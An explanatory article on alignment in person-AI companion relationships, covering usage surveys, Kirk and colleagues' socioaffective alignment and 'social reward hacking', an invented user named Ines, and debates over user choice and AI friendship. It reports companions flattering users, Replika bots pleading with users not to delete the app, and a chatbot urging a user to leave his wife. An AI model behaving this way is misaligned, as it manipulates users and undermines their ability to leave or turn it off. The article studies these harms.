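# Alignment in individual relationships between people and AI companions: trust, memory, dependence and emotional influence

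## AI companions, and what alignment means for one person

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI sell companionship, and their users pick or design a character to talk with. But most people who look for company from an AI use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which its maker offers mainly for writing, coding and looking things up. Both kinds of product count as companions when people use them this way.

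People treated machines as company long before AI companions existed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using a few preset rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) retell this story in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* to show that people can treat a machine as company even if it is not very intelligent or convincingly human. They draw on research going back to the 1990s to name two conditions for this. The machine has to give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it has to seem like the source of its words. A phone only carries other people's words, so people do not befriend it even if they use it for five hours a day.

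### How a companion works

An AI companion is built on a language model, a program that computes which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Developers build the model in two stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and the conventions of many kinds of writing, including love letters and advice columns. People then rate its replies, or choose the better of two, and further training uses these judgements as a reward signal to make replies like the favoured ones more likely.

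Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point to a mismatch at this second stage. Developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and then release them to people who will talk to them for months. (Hannah Rose Kirk, of the University of Oxford, is the lead author of both works: the earlier one is an essay and this one reports a trial.)

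A trained model can write in almost any voice, and its personality may shift between contexts. To give it a steady character, called a persona, the developer adds instructions before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, that set a name, a manner, some limits and perhaps a life story. Many products let users write part of these instructions. Developers can also establish a persona more firmly by training the model further on examples of it. A stable identity is a large part of why the system seems like a person.

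The last ingredient is stored information about the user. A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the software sends it the instructions and the conversation so far each time the user writes. When a new conversation starts, that record is gone unless the software has saved something, such as notes on the user's job and family or the text of old chats, and inserts it again. Information kept in this way is persistent memory, and how well it serves the user is a question in its own right. In their essay Kirk and colleagues list three features that people look for in a relationship:

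- interdependence, where each party's behaviour affects the other's outcomes;
- irreplaceability, where the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place;
- continuity, where past exchanges bear on later ones.

Chatbots that started each conversation afresh offered little of any of these. Memory supplies continuity directly, and it also helps with the other two, since a system that has stored a year of someone's confidences is hard to replace.

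So every reply depends on the trained model, the persona instructions, the stored notes and the conversation. The user writes only part of this, and the provider controls the rest and can change it suddenly. That matters a great deal once someone has grown attached to the companion.

General assistants have also become more like companions. In the trial paper, Kirk and colleagues define relationship-seeking behaviour as a mixture of human-like cues (humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and behaviour that builds a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another AI model, GPT-4.1, score the replies for this behaviour from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. The exact rate should be treated with some caution because an AI model did the scoring,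 but the upward trend is consistent with the usage figures.

### Who uses them

The trial paper also has the best baseline figures for adults. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed their 2,028 participants, a sample that matched the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% and AI designed for companionship for 5% (apparently as shares of those who had used AI in this way). The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, or roughly 45% between the ages of 20 and 50. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely to have used it for these purposes. These figures may be a little high, because people who volunteer for a month of conversations with an AI may be keener on the technology than other people.

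An American survey from May 2026 had similar results. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with general assistants. A third of those users, or about 9% of adults online, call their AI a friend. The detailed answers come from a YouGov poll of 1,000 such users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which had a margin of error of 3.68 points. This group includes people who turn to a chatbot for entertainment or relationship advice as well as those who want romance or relief from loneliness, according to iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*.

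Survey figures on AI companionship among American teenagers range from 12% to 72%, and most of the gap seems to come from what the researchers asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once, under a definition that included Character.AI, Replika, and also ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions. A teenager who tried a character app once out of curiosity would count towards the 72% but probably not the 12%.

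The most useful 2026 figure for young people lies between the two. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a polling firm surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March. Of those who use AI, 37% (about 32% of all the children) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 48% among AI users aged 16 and 17. Only 5% of all the AI users surveyed did this daily. Asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

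There is less data from outside the United States and Britain. In mid-2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais* reports that in the median country, 33% had used AI for company or as a friend at some point. The figure is a rough guide because the researchers used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries.

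Trying an AI for company is therefore common, but daily use is much rarer, at about one person in twenty-five in the British sample, which would be roughly two million adults nationwide. Few people use dedicated companion apps, but those who do tend to spend a lot of time on them. A 2023 comparison cited by Kirk and colleagues found that Character.AI users stayed about four times as long as ChatGPT users.

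### Three scales of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what it should, by the standard of the people it serves or affects. Developers usually specify or demonstrate the goals they want the system to pursue, check its behaviour against them, and correct it where it falls short. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have mostly assumed that human goals are settled beforehand and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues dispute this assumption.

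Researchers look for alignment failures at different scales. Engineers ask whether the model follows its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. Scholars of institutions, who take a "sociotechnical" approach, ask whose values went into that document and what rules and incentives affect the company that wrote it. Kirk and colleagues add a smaller scale, one user and one AI. Their term "socioaffective alignment" covers how an AI behaves within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, where each influences the other.

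| Scale | Object judged | Time span | Who sees a failure | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: does the model follow its specification? | The model's replies to test prompts | A reply or a conversation | The developer's testers | The developer, by retraining or new instructions |
| Institution: whose values, what rules, what incentives? | The company, its market and the law | Years | Regulators, courts, journalists, researchers with data on many users | Legislators, regulators, the company's management |
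| Single relationship: what do months of talk do to this person? | Changes in one person's habits, wants and ties to others | Months to years | The user, or a relative or friend who notices | The user, by changing settings or leaving; the provider, in part, by redesign |

An AI companion can be aligned at one level and misaligned at another. If a company's specification tells the model to keep people talking and the model does so, the technical work has succeeded, but the company has failed by choosing that goal. Other industries have learned to look at more than one level. Kirk and colleagues point to aviation and workplace safety, where engineers study both the overloaded operator and the organisation that drew up the rota.

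The bottom row of the table depends mainly on the user's own account, which may be unreliable because the relationship may be changing her judgement. The provider has the transcripts but knows nothing else about her life, while her friends see her life but not the transcripts.

### Six months with one user

Ines, an invented user, is 31 and has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. In the first month she uses a general AI assistant for work emails. One evening she asks it how to handle a colleague who talks over her, and it gives her good advice on what to say and when. By the second month she writes to it most evenings. The software has stored that she is new in town, sleeps badly and finds the colleague tiring, so she no longer has to explain these things.

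In the third month, some coworkers invite Ines to dinner. She is worn out and asks the assistant whether it would be rude to stay at home. The assistant says that it is fine to rest and that she could propose a lunch instead. She stays at home, never proposes the lunch, and chats with the assistant until midnight. In the fourth month, she starts discussing her sister's messages with it before she answers them. In the fifth, she writes that nobody else understands her, and it replies warmly, adding that friendships in a new place take time. By the end of the sixth month, the invitations have stopped. Ines sleeps an hour less than she did and calls her sister twice a month instead of twice a week. She gives the app the top rating whenever it prompts her for one.

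Each of those replies is kind and accurate, and several steer her towards other people. A tester who read them all, one at a time and in random order, would pass every one.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each evening's talk lowers the chance that Ines accepts the next invitation by a quarter of a percentage point. No experiment of ordinary size could detect that in a single conversation, but after 180 evenings the chance has fallen by 45 points, perhaps from 60% to 15%. Tests of single replies miss this harm because it builds up over many conversations. Her ratings don't reveal it either, because by June she has got used to evenings that would have worried her in January.

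The charge against the assistant would still be hard to prove. Ines might have been just as isolated without it, and lonelier. After the same reply that Thursday, she might also have sent the lunch invitation and had three friends by June. The replies would pass the same tests in either case, so the tests don't show whether a companion helped or did harm.

A specification could require the model to support the user's long-term well-being, and that requirement can guide training. But laboratory work alone can't show whether the model meets it. Someone has to follow people over time and compare them with others who had a different companion or none. Kirk and colleagues did this in a trial that lasted four weeks, compared with the six months of Ines's story, and found signs that people can go on wanting an AI's company while they enjoy it less.

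Writers who accept all of this still disagree about how to do right by Ines. Some, including Kirk, argue that alignment has to hold within the relationship, so a companion that gradually damages the rest of her life is misaligned even if each reply scores well. Others argue that attachment to an AI can be good in itself, and that Ines, as an adult, has the right to decide whether hers is. Still others blame the company, which designs the companion, makes money from the evenings she spends with it, and can change or withdraw it at will. They want rules for the company before anyone tries to repair the relationship.

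## The view that alignment must hold inside the relationship

Kirk and colleagues make the fullest case for judging an AI by what happens between it and one user over time. Their essay opens with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot persona without expecting or wanting to. The blogger chatted for hours without breaks, came to enjoy the persona's company more than almost anyone else's, and noticed that it never got tired or slower to reply. The blogger later compared the experience to a hacker exploiting security holes in the brain. Kirk and colleagues wanted to explain how this happens and why people who work on AI safety should care.

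### How the argument runs

People enjoy being liked and understood, and the brain's reward system treats this much like a material reward. Kirk and colleagues cite research finding that almost any cooperative partner can prompt this response, and that rejection activates parts of the brain that also respond to physical pain. Machines can prompt the same reactions. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people preferred computers that matched their personality, grew more like them over time and flattered them.

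A relationship takes more than pleasant cues. Most people feel no bond with a recommendation system, even one that holds a detailed record of their tastes. Kirk and colleagues argue that AI systems are coming to offer interdependence, irreplaceability and continuity as they become more personalised and agentic. Memory lets the user and system keep adjusting to each other. An agentic system also carries out tasks, such as booking travel or answering messages, so someone who relies on it has practical as well as emotional reasons to keep it.

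Kirk and colleagues say that the user's perception of the relationship matters, and that whether the AI "feels" itself to be in a relationship is "largely irrelevant". They say that current systems are not conscious or moved by emotion in the way people are. They compare the user's relationship with the AI to one-sided friendships and to audiences' attachment to people on television, which affect how people behave and how well they feel even though nobody returns the affection.

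Finally, a close relationship complicates alignment itself, because the system can change both the goals it is meant to learn (the reward function) and the feedback on how well it meets them (the reward signal). The relationship can change what the user wants. It can also change how she judges the replies, since people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, and may feel indebted to that person or want to please them.

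A made-up example shows the problem. In January Ines, the newcomer with the AI assistant, would rate a dinner with her coworkers at 8 out of 10 and an evening with the assistant at 5. The assistant can't give her a dinner, so 5 is the best it can do. By June, after months of easy evenings, she would rate the assistant at 7 and a dinner at 4, although the assistant's replies are no better. By her January standards, choosing the assistant over a dinner loses her three points, but by her June standards it gains her three. A developer who assumes that her goals are fixed has no way to choose between the two standards, and will probably use June's because they are the latest.

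Kirk and colleagues conclude that judging alignment means studying the person as well as the AI's replies, and deciding which goals are worth promoting. Some parts of their argument have more support than others. Decades of experiments show that people respond socially to machines, but most of those experiments lasted a single session, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. The argument depends most on the claim that a sustained bond with an AI changes what people want, which had received little empirical study when they wrote.

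### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases to make more mess to clean up. People do it too. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025), an essay on what AI research can learn from caregiving, retells the story of an economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began giving him more water to drink so that she could earn more.

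Kirk and colleagues combine this idea with social engineering, the security term for winning someone's trust to get their money or secrets. Victims of romance fraud in Britain reported losing £94.7 million in a year, so people are clearly vulnerable to it. The result is social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social and relational cues to shape what a user wants and perceives, in a way that earns the system short-term rewards but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. These rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings.

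The first example is sycophancy. Training rewards replies that people approve of, so models learn to agree and flatter. People often like this, but Kirk and colleagues cite research in which flattery led adults to worse strategic decisions and overpraised children showed more signs of narcissism. Those studies dealt with praise from other people, so they show that flattery can do harm but not how much harm it does when it comes from a chatbot.

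Kirk and colleagues' other example is a companion that discourages its user from leaving, as Replika chatbots have done by urging users not to delete the app. They compare this to a failure of corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify an AI system or shut it down without resistance. Safety researchers usually picture a system that interferes with its own off switch. A companion can stay on without interfering, or even pleading, if its user is too attached to turn it off. The outcome is the same in that nobody turns the system off, but the comparison fits the mechanism less well because the companion need not have any goal of staying on.

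Companies can design for such effects, much as some websites use misleading buttons to keep people subscribed. Kirk and colleagues worry more about unintended effects, because people can learn to guard against a scammer but have a hard time noticing, let alone resisting, an effect that neither they nor the developer intended. They also suspect that studies of AI persuasion understate the risk, because those studies typically test a single exchange with an unfamiliar AI.

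The definition is hard to apply because a flattering reply only counts as social reward hacking if it harms the user's long-term well-being, and a transcript like Ines's doesn't show that. Applying it also requires an account of what long-term well-being is.

### Three dilemmas

Kirk and colleagues base their account on Basic Psychological Needs Theory, a theory of motivation which holds that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness to do well. They link each need to a dilemma. All three dilemmas arise within one person, whereas most debates about whose values AI should follow concern conflicts between groups.

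Competence, the experience of mastering something, raises the question of how to weigh a person's present self against her future self. An assistant that writes Ines's difficult messages satisfies her tonight, but after a year of this she might be worse at writing them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that designers could build in friction, meaning small obstacles that nudge people to do some of the work themselves. The assistant might ask Ines for a rough draft before offering its own. If she has asked for that kind of help, it could also try to persuade her to change by giving evidence and reasons.

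Autonomy means making choices that are one's own and not brought about by anyone else. The dilemma is how to preserve it in a relationship that keeps reshaping one's preferences. Some writers hope that personal AI systems will protect autonomy by filtering out distractions and helping people choose when they have too many options. But a system can only do this if the user takes its suggestions, and she is more likely to take suggestions, good or bad, from something she feels close to.

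Relatedness, the sense of belonging, creates a dilemma about how to balance AI companionship against human company. A companion can ease loneliness and may meet part of this need. It can also damage other relationships directly, as when a chatbot told a user to leave his wife. Kirk and colleagues worry more broadly that people who get used to company without friction will become less able to compromise with others or tolerate their differences. Lonely people are also more likely to become attached to an AI, so loneliness and attachment could reinforce each other.

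These needs can conflict, and Kirk and colleagues don't rank them. If the assistant refuses to write to Ines's sister until Ines has tried to write the message herself, that may help Ines's competence, but it also overrides her choice about her own evening. Kirk and colleagues ask for systems that can detect harmful patterns early and help users recognise habits they would reject if they saw them clearly. That leaves users to settle the trade-offs themselves, provided they can see them.

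### The two-way version

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) also treats the target of alignment as something that changes over time. It reviews 411 publications, selected from 34,213 dated January 2019 to January 2024. Most treated alignment as a one-way process, in which developers adjust a system to fit human goals, and paid little attention to how people change through long use. The review cites a study of writing assistants in which the AI's help changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which gave developers new requirements to meet.

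Shen and colleagues' framework has two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" means training, steering and customising a system according to what people specify. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI, rather than teaching them to obey it. For the user of a companion, this might mean learning that a sympathetic reply is no proof that the advice is sound, or relying on the system less after it has been wrong. Shen and colleagues also listed human values and noted which ones researchers had neglected, including loyalty, a striking gap for anyone interested in companions.

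Some writers on internet forums about AI alignment take the two-way idea further. They describe trust as something both sides build slowly by remembering what matters, correcting mistakes and repairing the damage. Suppose Ines tells her assistant that her sister is going through a divorce and that it should stop making jokes about marriage. If it jokes about marriage again the following week, she will probably feel that it didn't care. On this view, when Ines corrected the system she was showing it what she values as well as giving it a fact to store, and an aligned system would treat the correction that way. These writers want developers to build in memory for what a user has marked as important, ways of tracking whether the system has earned the user's trust, and a way of making amends. They usually propose these as additions to general values such as honesty and avoiding harm, not as a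 replacement for other safety work.

Kirk and colleagues also describe mutual influence, but they treat the user as the only party whose experience counts. Shen and colleagues expect the user to learn and adapt too, although they don't claim that the AI is owed anything. The forum writers give the AI a role with duties. Some go further and argue that people should treat a capable model as a genuine partner in conversation, whatever its inner life, partly because habitually using it as a mere instrument is bad for the person. Research on *relational norms*, which studies what people expect of each other in different roles, casts some doubt on how mutual the relationship can be. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction* notes that AI systems have no welfare needs on most accounts, so people may expect an AI to care for them without expecting to care for it.

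The practical part of the proposal doesn't depend on the AI having feelings. Software can store a correction, check it before replying and admit an error, and users would be better off if it did. But an apology is also a social cue, and a system that is good at making up after a quarrel may also be good at keeping a user who should leave. The essays offer little to help an engineer distinguish repair that helps users from repair that keeps them in a relationship they should leave.

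### Which relationships are appropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) look for the minimum standards a relationship between a person and an AI assistant should meet. They define an appropriate relationship as one that is not inappropriate, because they want to rule out bad relationships while leaving each person to decide what sort of relationship, if any, to have with an AI. A chapter by the same team in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that they leave this open because users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship looks like.

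They take their standards from the ethics of human relationships and connect each to a risk:

- Benefit. If the burdens of a relationship consistently outweigh what it gives, there is a case against it. An assistant that gives dangerous advice or disturbs its user fails here.
- Flourishing. A relationship should leave people room to grow into who they want to be. An AI that always agrees may deprive them of the occasions on which they would have questioned themselves.
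- Autonomy. People should act on their own motives. Someone who finds it very hard to part with an assistant has become emotionally dependent on it, and others could exploit this to influence her.
- Care. Those who take on someone's needs should go on meeting them. This duty falls on developers, since an AI can imitate concern without having any. People may come to rely on an assistant for everyday tasks or for company, and a developer that withdraws it should take steps to limit the harm.

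Manzini and colleagues make two points that complicate the forum writers' account of trust. The first is that when one person lets another down, the person who was let down can show disappointment or anger, or withdraw trust, and this usually hurts the other person. An AI has no feelings to hurt, so it can influence a user's emotions but she can't influence it in the same way. The second is that norms depend on roles. People expect confidentiality from a therapist but not from a shopkeeper, and a general assistant may play several roles in an hour. If a child learning to code with an AI tutor starts to confide in it, it is unclear whether the standards for tutors or for counsellors should apply.

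Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by having them send messages that suggest they missed the user. They also recommend testing for dependence even when developers did not intend it. They suggest that therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance, could serve as a model.

They draw on Western philosophy and doubt that their standards reflect how other cultures see the matter. They also acknowledge that some people may choose an AI because it is unlike a human, in which case the rules of human friendship may be the wrong place to start. Five of the six authors list a Google affiliation, and one of the five, Iason Gabriel, also co-wrote the essay by Kirk and colleagues. The two works agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent of each other.

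### Who decides what is good for the user

A critic can accept that a companion changes its user and still object to the remedy. If the AI is to serve Ines's long-term good, someone she has never met has to decide what that good is. She is an adult, and many adults spend their evenings in ways their friends think are bad for them.

The trouble with simply giving people what they choose is that their choices can mislead. Christian describes a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what someone does, infers the goal and then helps to achieve it. Faced with a compulsive gambler, it would conclude that the person wants to gamble and would help. A good carer sometimes refuses. Christian offers four possible grounds for doing so, without choosing between them:

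1. The carer, or society, has goals of its own that override the person's. Language models that refuse to help build a bomb follow a version of this.
2. The person's future self will be grateful, as grown children may be glad that their parents limited their sweets.
3. The person's own goals conflict, and the carer serves the higher ones.
4. Some things are good for people whatever they happen to want.

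He writes mostly about parents and children, and his grounds apply less easily to an adult who never asked to be looked after. The first ground gives no reason to interfere with how Ines spends her evenings, because she harms nobody else. The others might, but they depend on judgements about her future, priorities or well-being that an assistant is badly placed to make.

Drawing on earlier work by Gabriel, Shen and colleagues list six goals that a system might align with, each of which has a known weakness. The table applies the goals to the evening when Ines, tired after work, asked whether she could skip her coworkers' dinner.

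| The AI follows the user's... | What that might mean for Ines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer her question about whether it is rude to stay at home | Nobody can spell out everything they care about, so the system pursues a stand-in |
| Intentions | Help her rest without offending anyone | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Chat until midnight, because she usually does | People prefer things that harm them, and adapt their preferences to their situation |
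| Informed preferences | Suggest going for an hour, if a rested and well-informed Ines would want that | Someone has to correct the preferences that the system actually observes |
| Interests | Press her to go, if friends are good for her whatever she wants | An interest in something does not make it right, and people's interests conflict |
| Values | Do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Someone has to choose the values, and someone has to choose who chooses |

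Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal of alignment. But in deciding how an AI should treat one person on one evening, the choice is mostly between revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests. Moving down the table from revealed preferences to interests gives the AI more room to protect Ines and to overrule her.

One reply from defenders of the view is that refusing to choose is also a choice. Companies have commercial reasons to build assistants that satisfy immediate wants, and, as Manzini and colleagues point out, clicks and ratings are easier to optimise than what people would want after careful thought. A system trained on clicks and ratings already favours what Ines wants now, without anyone having asked her.

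They can also say that the user should decide, but with better opportunities to do so. Manzini and colleagues warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions that conflict with the user's own idea of her well-being. They propose a model from medicine in which doctor and patient decide together, with the doctor contributing knowledge and the patient her values and circumstances. In January, Ines could tell the assistant that she wants to make friends in the city and would like it to push her a little. When it then suggests going to the dinner for an hour, it is following her instructions. This answers the charge of paternalism quite well for people who have told the system what they want, but much less well for someone who never thought to say, or whose loneliness has already narrowed what she hopes for.

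Under the minimal standard, developers don't need a complete theory of the good life to stop a chatbot from begging a user to stay, just as people can agree that a friendship is abusive without agreeing on the ideal friendship. That seems right, but the standard covers only conduct that looks bad when examined, and nothing Ines's assistant said looks bad in that way.

### Telling legitimate change from undue influence

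Even if Ines decides for herself, the companion may have shaped her decision. That alone isn't a reason to object, because friends, books and new cities also change what people want, often for the better. The view needs a way to distinguish acceptable influence from undue influence, and Kirk and colleagues concede that this is hard in practice.

One approach judges influence by its method. Manzini and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people truthful reasons, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how they decide, often covertly, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The distinction works well for a companion that makes its user feel guilty for logging off, but not for Ines, whose assistant answered honestly and didn't pressure her. If months of such answers changed what she wanted, they did so through their number and convenience,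 which none of the three categories covers.

Another approach asks whether the person would endorse the change if she understood how it came about. Kirk and colleagues rely on this test when they ask for systems that help users notice patterns they would not accept on reflection. But the person who reflects has already changed. By June, Ines may sincerely approve of the past half-year, just as a sect member may sincerely approve of having joined.

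There are ways to make the test less circular. Ines could write down in January what she hopes the year will bring and compare it with how things stand in June. She could also spend a few weeks without the assistant before judging, on the theory that a preference has a better claim to be her own if it survives a break and she knows where it came from. Researchers can compare how wants changed among people who used different companions, and some have begun to model mathematically how a system's actions change the preferences it serves. None of these methods would settle every case. Her January hopes might have been naive, and a few weeks apart might show only how much she misses the assistant.

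It also helps to ask who gains from a change in what someone wants. Suppose Ines comes to want more evenings with the assistant and fewer with other people. This benefits the company that runs the assistant, so there is reason to examine closely how her preference changed. If the assistant had instead talked her into the dinner and she had made friends there, it would also have influenced her, but the company would have lost some of her evenings. Christian holds that real care should enable people to care for each other and eventually to stop needing the carer. A change that makes the companion easier to leave is therefore less suspect than one that makes it harder to leave.

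## The view that attachment to an AI can be good and is the user's choice

Ines could answer her critics by saying that she likes her evenings as they are, that they hurt nobody, and that at 31 she is old enough to decide for herself. Many people with AI companions say something similar, and some psychologists, philosophers and developers agree at least in part, though few accept the whole argument. A psychologist may think that attachment to an AI can be healthy but still want limits on how companies sell it, and a developer may defend adults' freedom to form such attachments without claiming that they benefit from them.

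### The case for letting users choose

The case for attachment to an AI starts from the claim that comfort is real whatever produces it. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) reports that Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, used his ChatGPT companion's advice and encouragement to improve his diet, pay off debt and become a better partner to his girlfriend. "It really has improved every single part of my life," he said. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) quotes the computational social scientist Ryan Boyd, who said that when users feel "seen" by a chatbot, this happens entirely on the human side. Defenders can agree, because the relief they value is also something the user feels.

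Accounts like Smith's are easy to find, but it is hard to tell how typical they are. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts from Reddit's main community for people with AI partners. Many users reported that their lives were better on balance and few reported harm, though some acknowledged emotional dependence. However, people who are happy with an AI partner are more likely to join such a community and stay in it. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of how Reddit users discuss AI romance, classed only 200 posts, about 6%, as openly happy and affectionate. Many others described satisfaction that declined over time, and some described psychological harm or trouble with partners and friends. Neither study can show whether the happy users would have been worse off without a companion.

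Defenders also point out that people have always drawn security from attachments that aren't returned as a friend would return them, such as a child's to a blanket or a religious person's to God. An essay by the philosopher John Danaher, published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, describes Boomer, a bomb disposal robot destroyed in Iraq. The soldiers who had worked with Boomer gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute, and few people would call them foolish. The comparison with a blanket is imperfect, because an AI companion answers its user and its manufacturer can alter it after the user has grown fond of it.

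In a working paper summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, notes that people become attached to family, pets, celebrities and objects. He argues that AI companions can provoke the same response more strongly because they reply at once and rarely reject anyone. Whether these bonds meet the psychological definition of attachment is a separate question. "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," he says in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, adding that it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But the point of a secure attachment is to let someone go out into the world, he says, and a companion that makes its user feel guilty for leaving defeats that purpose. By this standard Smith's attachment looks healthy, since he spent this year's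 Valentine's Day with his girlfriend, but Ines's doesn't, although her assistant never made her feel guilty.

Some users have no good human alternative. Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old in Massachusetts whom Tait interviewed, has an autoimmune disorder, a husband who works long hours, and friends and family in another country. She says her options are "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot". Rob, a software engineer, began his relationship with an AI while he was caring for two unwell relatives. He says he would have gone to lunch with a good friend if one had offered, but nobody did. For people like them, the fair comparison is between an AI companion and nobody. Ines is in a different position because her coworkers did invite her.

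Another argument for this view is that adults may choose their own relationships. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defended this principle. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) gave the company's internal motto as "Treat our adult users like adults" and said that an adult who asks for flirtatious conversation should get it. A month later, he told critics of OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

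OpenAI didn't carry out that plan. It delayed the feature twice and then put it off indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company now wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. Other developers never shared Altman's view. Vera's companion is a customised version of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called AI romance "a terrible use of AI" and said that Claude can never be anyone's partner, according to Shibu's *Anthropic President Says This Is 'a Terrible Use of AI'* (2026).

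Users make the same claim more forcefully. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from the protest that followed, including this one. Only 31 posts described the change as forced on users, but about half of those made claims about rights, compared with 15% of the others. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the protest until March 2026 and covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. An AI model classified the posts, and campaigners don't speak for everyone who used GPT-4o. Still, the figures show that many protesters thought OpenAI had wronged them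 as well as made them sad.

The principle of free choice doesn't fully support what these protesters ask for. If adults may choose their relationships, others shouldn't stop Vera from talking to her companion. But it doesn't follow that a company must keep supplying it, just as a café's regulars can't require the owner to stay open.

That gap is why defenders add that removing a companion can do harm. Users of both Replika and ChatGPT have reacted to major updates with something like grief. TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* reports that China's rules on companions, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid AI tools to induce emotional dependence, and that some companies disabled personality features rather than comply, which left many users heartbroken. Amy Sutton, a therapist quoted there, favours more regulation but warns that a ban may "just push the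 issue elsewhere", because the pubs, parks and youth clubs where people used to meet have closed or lost their funding. The argument about harm applies to people who are already attached. It gives no reason to encourage new attachments, and could be a reason to discourage them if companies are likely to keep altering their products.

### What an aligned companion does on this view

If this argument succeeds, a companion is aligned when it does what an informed adult user would endorse, and the provider doesn't override her choice for her own good. To be informed, as well as knowing that the companion is software, Ines would need to know that a company earns money from the evenings she spends with it and can change it, and that months of easy conversation may alter what she enjoys. If she still wanted a quiet evening, the companion should help her have one. It could mention the lunch once,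 as a friend might, and then drop the subject.

This standard agrees with Kirk and colleagues' on many points. Neither permits a companion that flatters users into bad decisions or pleads with them to stay, since few informed adults would ask for that. But Kirk and colleagues would count Ines's loss of her friends in the sixth month against the assistant even if she is content, while the user-choice view would do so only if she would object to the loss herself, knowing how it came about.

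They also disagree about what providers may do. Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A defender of user choice would see this as a failure of alignment when the user is an adult who is merely sad. OpenAI could have told her that another model might handle the subject better and let her decide. Rob has more control than most users because he wrote the platform that runs his companion. But the platform uses several language models, and their makers can change any that he doesn't run himself.

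### Whether a companion that cannot care can be a friend

The philosopher Arnet objects that AI companions can offer support or a kind word but never the mutual caring of the truest friendship. The disagreement about what friendship requires is much older than chatbots. As *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) explains, Aristotle required friends to wish each other well for the other's own sake. Epicurus saw a friend as someone whose presence reduces fear and brings peace of mind, and on one reading, he did not require the goodwill to be mutual.

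Danaher takes on Aristotle's version, which is harder for him to meet. In the IEET essay he distinguishes friendships of utility, friendships of pleasure, and the "Aristotelian" kind, in which people share values and make each other better. He lists four conditions for the last kind:

- mutuality: the friends share values and interests;
- honesty: they present themselves as they are;
- equality: neither thinks the other inferior;
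- diversity: they spend time together in varied circumstances.

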